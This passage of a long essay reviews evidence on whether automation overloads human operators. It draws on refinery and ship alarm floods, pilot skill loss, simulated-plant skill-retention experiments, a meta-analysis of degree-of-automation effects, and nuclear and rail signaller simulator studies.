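These limits are probably best understood as professional rules of thumb. At ten alarms in 10 minutes, the operator has one minute for each, which is plenty for a familiar alarm but far too little for a fault nobody has seen before. The documents agree closely, but they are not independent. IEC 62682 grew out of ISA-18.2, and EEMUA's guidance drew heavily on a 1998 research report for HSE. According to Human Factors 101, that report found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, notes in *Fatal Naphtha Release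 and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) that several other industry bodies often refer to ISA-18.2.

The CSB also identifies a more practical problem with measuring time in flood over at least 30 days, as ISA-18.2 does. One percent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the 1% target even if all of its flooding fell on one operator during a single seven-hour emergency. A monthly average can hide this peak, just as a shift average can hide a signaller's worst hour.

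### How often plants exceed the limits

Plants have exceeded these limits routinely. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing from a professional body for energy workers, compares EEMUA's recommendations with actual figures from several industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
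| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The alarm rate in Milford Haven's last minutes, about 250 every 10 minutes, is well within this range of peaks. When a third of all alarms are marked high priority, the label also does little to help an operator choose between them.

Newer data from ships show worse alarm overload. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, analysed 40 million events from 11 vessels over more than 2,000 days for *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). Some alarm floods lasted for days. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* gives a peak of 4,691 alarms in 10 minutes, or almost eight a second. Fewer than half of the ships stayed under 30 alarms an hour, which is five times the rate of one every 10 minutes.

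However, the number of alarms is a poor measure of how much work people do. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, but its engineers estimated 22. As another cruise ship left port, the system logged 106 alarms, but observers saw the watchkeeper deal with 42, silencing 34 of them as repeated, irrelevant or illogical. The other logged alarms had sounded at the same moment as something else, or could not sound again because the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them. The crew's mental workload was therefore much lower than the log suggests, but only because they ignored most of the alarms, including any that mattered.

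Alarms can also make people less able to handle an emergency. Some ships have engine rooms that can run unattended at night, so they need fewer engineers and those on board can sleep. On these ships, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An engineer who has been up twice in the night will probably be less able to cope when something serious happens the next day.

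### Twelve hours at Toledo

The clearest record of a peak in alarms comes from the CSB's investigation of a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, near Toledo. One of the refinery's control desks, normally run by a single operator, averaged about five alarms an hour in January 2022. The average was nine an hour on 19 September and 254 the next day.

That morning, a leak and the emergency shutdown of one unit upset several others. The alarms reached flood level at about 7 a.m. and stayed there for nearly 12 hours, apart from two 10-minute breaks. At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to empty a drum that was overfilling with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. The naphtha filled a tower downstream, flowed through an open bypass and reached a second drum that was meant to hold fuel gas. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, drained the naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught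 fire at 6:46 p.m., killing them both.

The second drum's high-level alarm had sounded at 6:10 p.m. A control room operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, just after another alarm warned that the level had risen further. In those seven minutes the desk received 55 alarms. One operator recalled feeling "very overwhelmed" and said alarms were "still just pouring in" although almost everything was in manual control by then.

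In the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow in the pipe carrying naphtha to the second drum. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. It was the clue the operators needed, but it sounded among hundreds of other alarms. CSB investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire started.

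Toledo supports the third premise well because we can compare ordinary and abnormal days at the same desk. It doesn't show how much of the operators' capacity the work took up, since nobody measured their workload. The CSB inferred overload from the alarm rate, the delays and the operators' own accounts.

### What happens to people as the load rises

Laboratory experiments can measure workload directly, though on much simpler tasks. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three four-minute games of Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. One game was easy, one was hard, and one started easy and became very hard. An alarm sounded five times in each game, and players had to switch it off as quickly as possible.

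Players did best in the easy game and worst in the hard one. Activity at the front of the brain rose with difficulty up to a point, then fell. The researchers suggest that players may have become mentally tired or disengaged. If so, overload may not always feel like frantic effort, and operators who stop reading their alarms may be reacting similarly. Heart and skin measurements barely differed between the games, even though players enjoyed the hard one much less.

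The experiment cannot show how many alarms are too many, because every game had the same number. Almost anyone would score worse at a faster game of Tetris, and 27 of the 30 players were students. The drone and air traffic experiments described earlier were closer to an operator's work, and their participants also did worse as the load rose.

### Help at the wrong time

Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied airline cockpits, coined the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that becomes a burden at busy times. His main example was the flight management computer, which follows the planned route during a long cruise. But if air traffic control assigns a different runway shortly before landing, one pilot may have to enter and check a new approach just when both should be watching the aircraft's speed and height and looking out for other traffic.

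An alarm system can be clumsy in the same way. At five alarms an hour, the rate at Toledo in January 2022, each alarm directs an operator who isn't busy to something worth checking. At 254 an hour, operators have to manage the alarms as well as the plant. One Toledo operator did this by "shelving" alarms, which hides them for a set time, and shelved the tower's two high-level alarms as it filled with naphtha. This was a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it took some attention and removed a later reminder that the tower was overfilling.

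Clumsy automation could cause the pattern in the five-step argument even if operators stayed alert and kept all their skills, because its effect depends on when the machine needs attention. One possible remedy is for designers to check whether each feature will still help the operator in an emergency.

### Bad alarms or too much automation?

Alarm floods may show only that a plant has badly designed alarms. At Toledo, six alarms produced 47% of the 765 activations in the last 75 minutes. The CSB report describes two simple remedies that the refinery could have used more. With a "deadband", an alarm cannot sound again until the reading has moved well back inside its limit. With a delay, it sounds only if the reading stays over the limit for a set time. The CSB concluded that such methods would have made the flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

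But removing the repeats would not have ended the flood. The 765 alarms came from 203 different sources, so nearly three quarters were repeats. If each source had sounded just once, the operators would still have had about 27 alarms every 10 minutes, almost three times the usual limit and within the range that EEMUA calls hard to cope with. These alarms sounded because many things really were going wrong in a connected plant. To reduce the number further, engineers would have had to work out in advance which related alarms to group, or which alarms to suppress because they did not matter in the plant's current state.

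Computers have probably made alarm floods worse by making alarms easier to add. An alarm on an old control panel needed its own lamp and wiring, but now an engineer can create one in software. Stanton cites a 1982 paper by Hoenig, Umbers and Andow which found that computer-based alarm systems had apparently increased operators' difficulties, for reasons that included more complex systems, more information and more emphasis on monitoring. Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) reports that bridge alarms per hour on ships in open sea have almost tripled in nearly two decades, which Lloyd's Register attributes to digital technology. Still, the operators at Three Mile Island faced an alarm flood on a panel of lights in 1979, so modern software is not the only cause.

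A plant without automatic control might also be much harder to handle in the same emergency. No one at Three Mile Island could have shut down the turbine in two seconds and the reactor in eight while also starting the emergency pumps. Bainbridge, although critical of much automation, argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that a plant should not be built if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

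By the last hour at Toledo, the operators had put almost everything into manual, so they were doing much of the work of an unautomated plant while also dealing with the alarms of an automated one. If the refinery had always run by hand, it would presumably have had more people to share that work, so some of the overload may have come from staffing that suited automatic control on an ordinary day. The accident report cannot separate this from the effects of the alarms because it has no comparison with a larger crew. Experiments that put the same people through a disruption with more and less automation, like the one with rail signallers, are better suited to the question.

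### What happens when firms cut alarms

Firms can often remove a large share of their alarms quickly. On the ships Lloyd's Register studied, the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total on average. On one large cruise ship, researchers worked through the top ten with the crew and cut the total by 21% in the first week, equivalent to about 102,000 alarms over six months. Information from the crew then led to a further 27% cut. On a second cruise ship, the same approach cut alarms by 32% in seven days.

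Most of the fixes were ordinary engineering. Many nuisance alarms came from faulty instruments, badly tuned controls or mistakes made when the ship was new, and crews could often correct these problems without the manufacturer. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), the full report on the research, concludes that modest engineering work can bring meaningful improvements. This suggests that automation does not have to produce large numbers of alarms.

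The remaining load can still be high. The two cuts on the first ship add up to somewhat less than half of its alarms. The same reduction on the ship with 105 alarms an hour would leave nearly 60, about ten times the rate for normal operation.

These cuts may also help more on ordinary days than in emergencies, because the most frequent alarms over six months are not necessarily the ones that sound in a crisis. Even at Toledo, where the six most frequent alarms came from the emergency itself, removing all six would have left about 54 alarms every 10 minutes. Operators would also have lost their best clue, the alarm for high flow in the pipe, which needed to sound once and stay visible.

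Lloyd's Register expects crews to respond faster when fewer alarms distract them. That is plausible, but it reports only alarm counts, not how quickly or how well people responded before and after. At Toledo, the refinery's new owner now follows EEMUA's limits for emergencies and tracks alarm floods daily. CSB's *Status change summary* describes this as a change in how the refinery monitors its alarms and also gives no results for operators. A convincing test would give the same crew the same simulated emergency with the old and new alarms, then compare how long they took to find the fault.

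### The emergencies that nobody investigates

Investigators write long reports about emergencies that end in explosions but rarely about those that operators bring under control, so a reader who knows only Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Toledo could easily conclude that alarm floods nearly always overwhelm operators.

The alarm data suggest that operators usually get through even severe alarm floods. The Energy Institute's figures include peaks as high as the one at Milford Haven, and disasters would be much more common if such peaks usually led to them. In July 2022, when the Toledo refinery was starting up after maintenance, the same desk was in alarm flood 13% of the time. If that figure covers the whole month, operators got through almost 100 hours of alarm floods two months before the fire. However, start-ups are planned, so many of those alarms were probably expected and easier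 to deal with.

Toledo also had an emergency much like the fatal one in 2019, when a boiler failed as cold weather arrived and the whole refinery lost steam. Operators opened the same valve to relieve the same overfull drum, and naphtha flowed through the same bypass into the fuel gas drum. That time they switched to a crude oil that produced less naphtha, partly closed the valve and drained the drum into the flare system and a sewer. No vapour cloud formed and nobody died. The refinery's own investigation recommended changes to a different piece of equipment but none to stop naphtha from reaching the fuel gas drum, so three years later the next crew had to notice the flow themselves.

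## Whether operators are less able to take over after automation

By the last hour of the emergency at Toledo, the operators were running almost everything by hand. The fourth step of the argument is that people in that position cope less well than if they had been in control all along.

Automation could reduce operators' ability to take over in two ways. Over months or years, they may lose skills they no longer use. Even skilled operators may also not know what the process has been doing when they have to take over. Researchers describe people in either state as "out of the loop", but the remedies differ. Regular practice should maintain skills, but operators would still need to know about recent problems in the process, such as a pump that has been running poorly for hours.

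Distinguishing skill loss from not knowing the system's current state also makes the evidence easier to interpret. People don't lose a well-learned skill during a one-hour experiment, so any trouble taking over must come from not knowing the current state or from the switch to manual control itself. When people return after two weeks to start up an idle plant, they have missed no recent history, so forgetting is the more likely cause.

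### Skills that operators stop using

According to Bainbridge, experienced operators controlling a process manually can bring it to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and leave it swinging around the target. The difference lies largely in judging how far to move a control and when. Bainbridge expected this judgement to suffer most from lack of use, so that after a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

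Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees too hot and takes five minutes to respond to cooling. A practised operator opens the cooling valve slightly and waits. An operator who is out of practice sees no change after two minutes and opens it further, and the reactor soon becomes too cold. The operator now has to correct the overcooling while working out whether the swing comes from the original fault or from their own actions.

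Bainbridge argued that operators' knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, many operators monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. An operator who was 30 then would be 73 now, so hardly any of that generation can still be working. If the concern was justified, studies of people who learned the job by hand will understate the problem for those who never did.

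### The picture that takes half an hour to build

Operators who control a process also keep a mental picture of its current state, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. For example, an operator may know that a tank will need draining within the hour and have decided to leave the spare pump alone. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

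An operator who takes over from a failed controller has no time to prepare. If the plant will reach a dangerous pressure in ten minutes, the emergency will be over before the operator understands what the plant is doing. Bainbridge argued that operators in this position have to act on minimal information.

However, people chose to take half an hour when nothing was wrong, and they could presumably manage with less. Manual operators don't know everything about a process either. Bainbridge accepted that they notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for control but may be just as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other readings.

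*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem had become. Once the autopilot was no longer flying, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

### Handing back control in the laboratory

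Strauch describes an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris investigated why automation can leave people less able to take over. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' rules. Depending on the group, the system made recommendations, acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or made every decision itself. After the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had worked alone.

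They also scored lower on situation awareness, their knowledge of what was going on. They had taken in the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller when people kept some control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following it. If they were right, showing operators more data would not be enough to maintain their situation awareness.

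Kaber and Endsley used a task more like process control. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes drifted to the centre. There were too many to clear them all, so the students had to decide which to deal with first. The experiment had ten levels of automation, which divided four jobs between person and computer: watching the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. In some ten-minute trials, the automation switched off three times without notice, for a minute each time, and the students had to do all four jobs themselves. In others, the screen froze while the students answered questions about the situation.

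*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that, while the automation worked, students dealt with more boxes if the computer helped carry out the actions. But having the computer carry out the task without them made them recover less well when the automation failed.

The same research found higher awareness and lower workload when the computer chose between the options, so automating part of a task does not always put people out of the loop. Some of the difficulty in recovering may come from switching from monitoring to controlling. Bainbridge cites a comment by Ephrath and Young that this takes time even when people choose when to switch.

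Someone watching drifting boxes on a screen also has almost no past events to keep track of. An operator who takes over a chemical plant may need to know about a valve that somebody closed six hours ago, so lacking a mental picture of the system's state could matter much more there. But plant operators know their equipment far better than students know a new game.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

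Some of the best evidence on how skills fade comes from aviation. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, people learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking that flying requires, such as remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

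Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience, in a simulator. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two still sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot on and 15% with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls.) The difference was not statistically significant.

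Partial automation sometimes caused more errors than no automation. When pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds if they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 6% when both aids were off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon. They made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science, a news service, that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.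 Only one got through all the phases without such an error.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after switching off the system that normally warns the crew. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not find out what. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

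Bainbridge had expected fine manual control to fade most, but these pilots had mainly lost thinking skills. Their results also suggest that the two ways of being out of the loop, losing skills and losing track of the current situation, may reinforce each other. Keeping track of an aircraft's position is itself a skill, and a pilot who has lost that skill will be slower to work out the situation again.

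The study by Casner and colleagues could not show directly that automation had caused the loss of skill, because it did not compare the pilots with others who had flown without automation or with their own earlier results. It found that pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that these pilots lost their skill because they had stopped following what the computer was doing. But a pilot who is easily distracted might make more errors even after a career of flying by hand.

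Doctors who work with AI may face a similar problem. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The software had only helped them spot growths, and they had still handled the instrument themselves. It may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups consisted of different patients and other things at the centres may have changed.

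### Two weeks away from a simulated plant

Process plants have this problem too, because operators may start up a unit only once in several years. Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, has studied it with a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. For *Is there one best way to support skill retention* (2018), Frank and Kluge taught 240 engineering students to start the plant, with 80 students learning each of three procedures. Two weeks later, the students had to start it again without help. Some had a half-hour refresher in between, in which one group ran the start-up four times with the manual beside them.

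The table shows how much gas the students produced, on average, in their best run after training and in their first attempt two weeks later.

| Start-up procedure | No refresher | Practice refresher |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 337 → 83 litres | 329 → 207 litres |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 396 → 19 litres | 378 → 106 litres |
| Two procedures at the same time | 490 → 44 litres | 435 → 294 litres |

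These figures exaggerate how much the students forgot because they compare a best run with a first attempt. The plant also produces gas only near the end of the procedure, so forgetting one step can mean producing none. Mistake counts show less forgetting. With the fixed order, students without a refresher went from making 11% of the possible mistakes to 53%, while those who had practised went from 20% to 26%.

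Operators with years of experience would probably forget much less in two weeks than students do after a two-hour lesson. The students also relearned quickly. In a similar experiment with 76 students, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, found that those without a refresher had caught up by their third attempt, and each attempt took no more than three minutes. Quick relearning helps when an operator can rehearse before a planned start-up, but an emergency may allow only one attempt.

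### How far practice can help

If practice preserves skill, a firm could automate its plant and keep its operators skilled by training them in a simulator. The loss of skill in the fourth premise would then be due more to poor training than to automation. The experiments in Bochum support this objection, as do aviation rules that already require practice. According to Casner and colleagues, these rules let pilots fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but only after up to six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more thought.

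It is harder to say how often plant operators need to practise. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, the practice group had their refresher only a week before the test, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, covers gaps in practice from one day to two years. The right interval probably depends on how well people learned the task and how much of it is mental work.

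Even a refresher as simple as watching a video can help employees recall a skill, though less experienced people gain more from practical exercises, according to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) report on a later research review by Klostermann, Kluge and colleagues. Frank and Kluge's students fit that pattern. After written refresher exercises, such as putting the steps in order and spotting errors, one group produced an average of less than one litre of gas on the procedure that depended on a temperature.

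Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was not possible. Some operators evidently wanted to stay in practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

She argues against the idea that simulators can solve the problem, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave even in a fault they can foresee. In her view, training for extreme situations should therefore teach general strategies rather than set responses. Casner and colleagues' results give this some support. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three failures than those who didn't, possibly because airlines practise only a few familiar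 failures. But the study had only 16 pilots, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

An unknown fault is also new to somebody who controls the plant by hand. Bainbridge's reply is an argument against automation only if daily manual control teaches operators something that helps with a fault they have never seen. This is plausible, since manual operators see how the process responds to thousands of small changes, but the experiments described here did not test it. Bainbridge also noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training.

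### Whether lost skill causes strain or only mistakes

An operator can make a mistake without feeling any strain. The pilots who forgot to set their final course had less to do at that moment and may have felt comfortable until they found themselves in the wrong place. Casner and colleagues did not measure workload, so the pilots' errors are not evidence of overload.

There are still good reasons to expect lost skill to raise mental strain. Mistakes create extra work, as when an operator overcools a reactor. Kluge and colleagues add that after a long break, people carry out a procedure less automatically, so it takes more of their attention and leaves less for anything else. The same emergency would then demand more of them than of someone in practice.

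Their experiment offers some evidence. During the three-minute start-up, students also had to report the level of one tank every 50 seconds, which the researchers used to measure mental workload. Right after training, students made about 2.8 of the three reports on average. Two weeks later, those who had practised in between made about 2.7 and the others about 1.8. However, nothing reminded the students to make these reports, so some may have missed them because they forgot the instruction rather than because they were overloaded.

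Before the test, Kluge and colleagues also put half of the students under pressure with a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. This had no clear effect on how much gas the students produced, but they made about half a report fewer on average. A refresher did not reduce the effect. The students apparently prioritized gas production, the main task, over reporting. A control-room operator who did the same might restart one unit successfully but miss a warning from another. Neither a good result on the main task nor a calm operator therefore proves that the takeover is going well.

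## Experiments that compare more automation with less

The most direct way to find out whether automation raises mental workload is to measure people's workload on the same task with more automation and with less. Human-factors researchers have run such experiments regularly since the early 1990s. In most of them, workload fell or stayed the same, at least while the automation was working.

### Eighteen experiments combined

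In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 of these experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They were looking for a pattern they call the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. They expected that the more a machine does, the better people perform and the lighter their workload while it works, but the worse they perform when it fails.

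The experiments covered tasks as different as air traffic control and process control, so the researchers needed a common way to rank systems by how automated they were. They based the ranking on the four stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A system ranked higher if it automated a later stage, did more of the work within a stage, or automated more stages. For example, hospital software that recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses the patient, and below software that also gives the drug through a pump. Doing the whole task by hand ranked zero. The ranks show the order of the systems but not how far apart they are.

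For each experiment, the researchers then calculated a rank correlation, which says how consistently one thing rises or falls as another rises. They used a version called Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, the formula is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people do a task in four versions, from manual to fully automatic, and rate their workload at 60, 50, 55 and 40. In five of the six possible pairs of versions, the more automated one has the lower workload. The exception is the middle pair, where workload rises from 50 to 55. The rank correlation is therefore (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that workload fell at every step up in automation, and +1 that it rose at every step.

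A rank correlation ignores the size of the change. Ratings of 60, 59, 58 and 57 would give −1, and so would ratings of 60, 40, 20 and 5. The researchers also treated any statistically insignificant difference as a tie, so a small experiment could easily produce a correlation of zero even if automation had a real effect.

The table gives the averages across experiments. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

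| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

So people tended to find their work easier with more automation. If automation generally raised mental workload, the last correlation should have been positive.

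The fall in workload is not firmly established, though. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with a test that looked only for a fall, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose strongly in two, so some kinds of automation may well add to it. People did somewhat better on second tasks when the main task was more automated (+0.29), which suggests that they had capacity to spare and gives the average fall a little more support, but five of the eight experiments that measured this found no relationship.

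These results describe workload while the automation was working. Only three experiments measured how well people did a second task after it had failed, and their average correlation was zero. The meta-analysis therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about average workload but almost none about peak workload, on which the five-step argument depends. People clearly performed worse after a failure if the machine had been doing more, but this may have been because they were overloaded, didn't know what was going on, or were slow to switch to manual control.

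The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only gathered or analysed information. In these, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, far stronger than the overall correlation. They suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is happening, so the risk rises sharply when a machine chooses instead. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so it needs more evidence before it is used as a design rule.

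### Do the results apply to a nuclear control room?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. One of the others used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts. The results might therefore exaggerate or understate the trouble real operators would have.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators. In a full-plant simulator, crews carried out test procedures on the pressure relief system. They used four versions of the procedures, one manual and three with increasing automation. During the work, a valve failed to close.

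The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple tasks.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the plant failed and the automation did not. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when people lose a machine's help or get wrong advice from it. In this experiment, the procedure software kept working after the valve stuck, and may have helped the crews handle the fault. This is a convincing defence of the lumberjack effect. But a fault in the plant while the computers still work is the sort of abnormal situation that the overload argument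 is about, and a relief valve that would not close was central to the accident at Three Mile Island. The experiment is therefore a better test of the overload argument than of the lumberjack effect, and its results did not support that argument.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which relied on operators' judgements of how important different readings were. This is a serious weakness, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The rise in awareness was also only just statistically significant. But the meta-analysis used some loose measures too. For instance, it counted following a computer's wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, although people may do that for other reasons.

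The operators' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better. They reported more difficulty staying in the loop when the procedures were more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not suffered, and Wickens and colleagues accuse them of discounting data that did not suit their argument. The ratings matter in a study of strain, because people can feel they are losing track of a process while still controlling it well. However, the ratings are not evidence of overload, since the crews' workload did not measurably rise.

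Another objection is that the experiment was too small. Each group used the versions in a different order, and there were eight crews per group. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so the result does not show that automation made no difference. The same is true of the many zeros in the meta-analysis.

Finally, Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not check whether automation helped in normal conditions and hurt in abnormal ones. This matters less, because they could still test the prediction that more automation makes failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

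### Three more nuclear studies

Jamieson and Skraaning also base their doubts on three other simulator studies, which they reanalysed and described in a 2018 set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

In 2002, researchers compared degrees of procedure automation in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. People worked more efficiently with the automated procedures, but automation had no effect on their workload, situation awareness or how well they handled failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they were free to ignore the software, so the study was a weak test of how crews would respond.

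In a 2009 experiment, the automation did far more. It took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, while operators who had never worked with anything like it helped when systems failed. These conditions should have been ideal for putting operators out of the loop. The researchers searched the performance data, videos, logs and interviews and found 17 probable cases of this, compared with 127 in which the operators seemed to be following events. After process experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the deterioration they had expected was absent.

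In the oldest study, from 1998, a team of experts sorted six realistic plant scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that order from records of how many automatic controllers, protective devices and programmed sequences had been active, for how long, and how much people had done by hand. Depending on the formula, they could produce almost any order. A laboratory task may have one computer that does more or less of the work, but a power plant has many automatic devices that start and stop as conditions change. This is a problem for the whole debate, because calling one hour in a control room "more automated" than another may have no definite meaning.

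This criticism also applies to the claim that automation overloads people. If the degree of automation in a plant is hard to define, so is any general law about its effect on workload, and it is more useful to ask how a particular device affects a specific job.

### Signallers and a closed platform

Balfe and colleagues compared more automation with less in a rail experiment, using expert operators and automation already in daily use. They measured workload before and during a disruption.

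Six signallers took part, all men with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. The researchers wanted more participants, but the box was short of staff. The signallers used the box's training simulator, which works like a real workstation, to run trains through an area they knew well.

Each signaller worked the same half-hour of the timetable three times. In the manual version, he chose and set every route on the screen. In the middle version, he could set up fixed paths in advance that trains followed automatically until he cancelled them. In the third version, Automatic Route Setting set the routes. The order varied between signallers.

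After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains round it. Every two minutes, the signaller rated his workload aloud on a nine-point scale designed for signallers.

| | Workload before the closure | Workload after | Rise | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Fixed automatic paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
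| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

Workload was lower with more automation both before and after the closure. With Automatic Route Setting, signallers rated the disruption as less work than normal running by hand. They also kept trains closest to the timetable, but the simulator gave only one score for the whole half-hour, so their performance during the disruption is unknown.

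But workload rose almost twice as much with Automatic Route Setting as with either of the other versions. With the software on, the signallers spent about six minutes of every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked by hand. After the closure, they watched the screens as actively as in the other versions. Balfe and colleagues think workload may have risen so steeply because it took effort to get involved again and work out where all the trains were.

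The signallers also had to stop the software from sending trains to the closed platform. They did this by placing "reminders", electronic markers that prevent any person or program from setting a route over a piece of track. This took them about 14 seconds of every 15 minutes with Automatic Route Setting, and only two or three seconds in the other versions. The automation created this extra work, but it was very little compared with the work of setting routes, which the software did for them.

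The workload ratings cover physical as well as mental effort. Signallers used the trackerball for more than six minutes in every 15 when working by hand and less than two with Automatic Route Setting, so their lower ratings with automation may be partly due to less clicking. Balfe and colleagues point out that workload ratings for manual work rose after the closure although trackerball use did not, so the ratings must include mental effort. This is a good argument, but it does not show how much of the difference between the versions was mental.

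### Why the interviews and the experiment disagree

In the same research group's earlier interviews, signallers described less physical work and possibly more mental work, and said automation gave no relief when trains ran late or equipment failed. In the experiment, automation gave relief in both situations. The two findings could both be right for several reasons.

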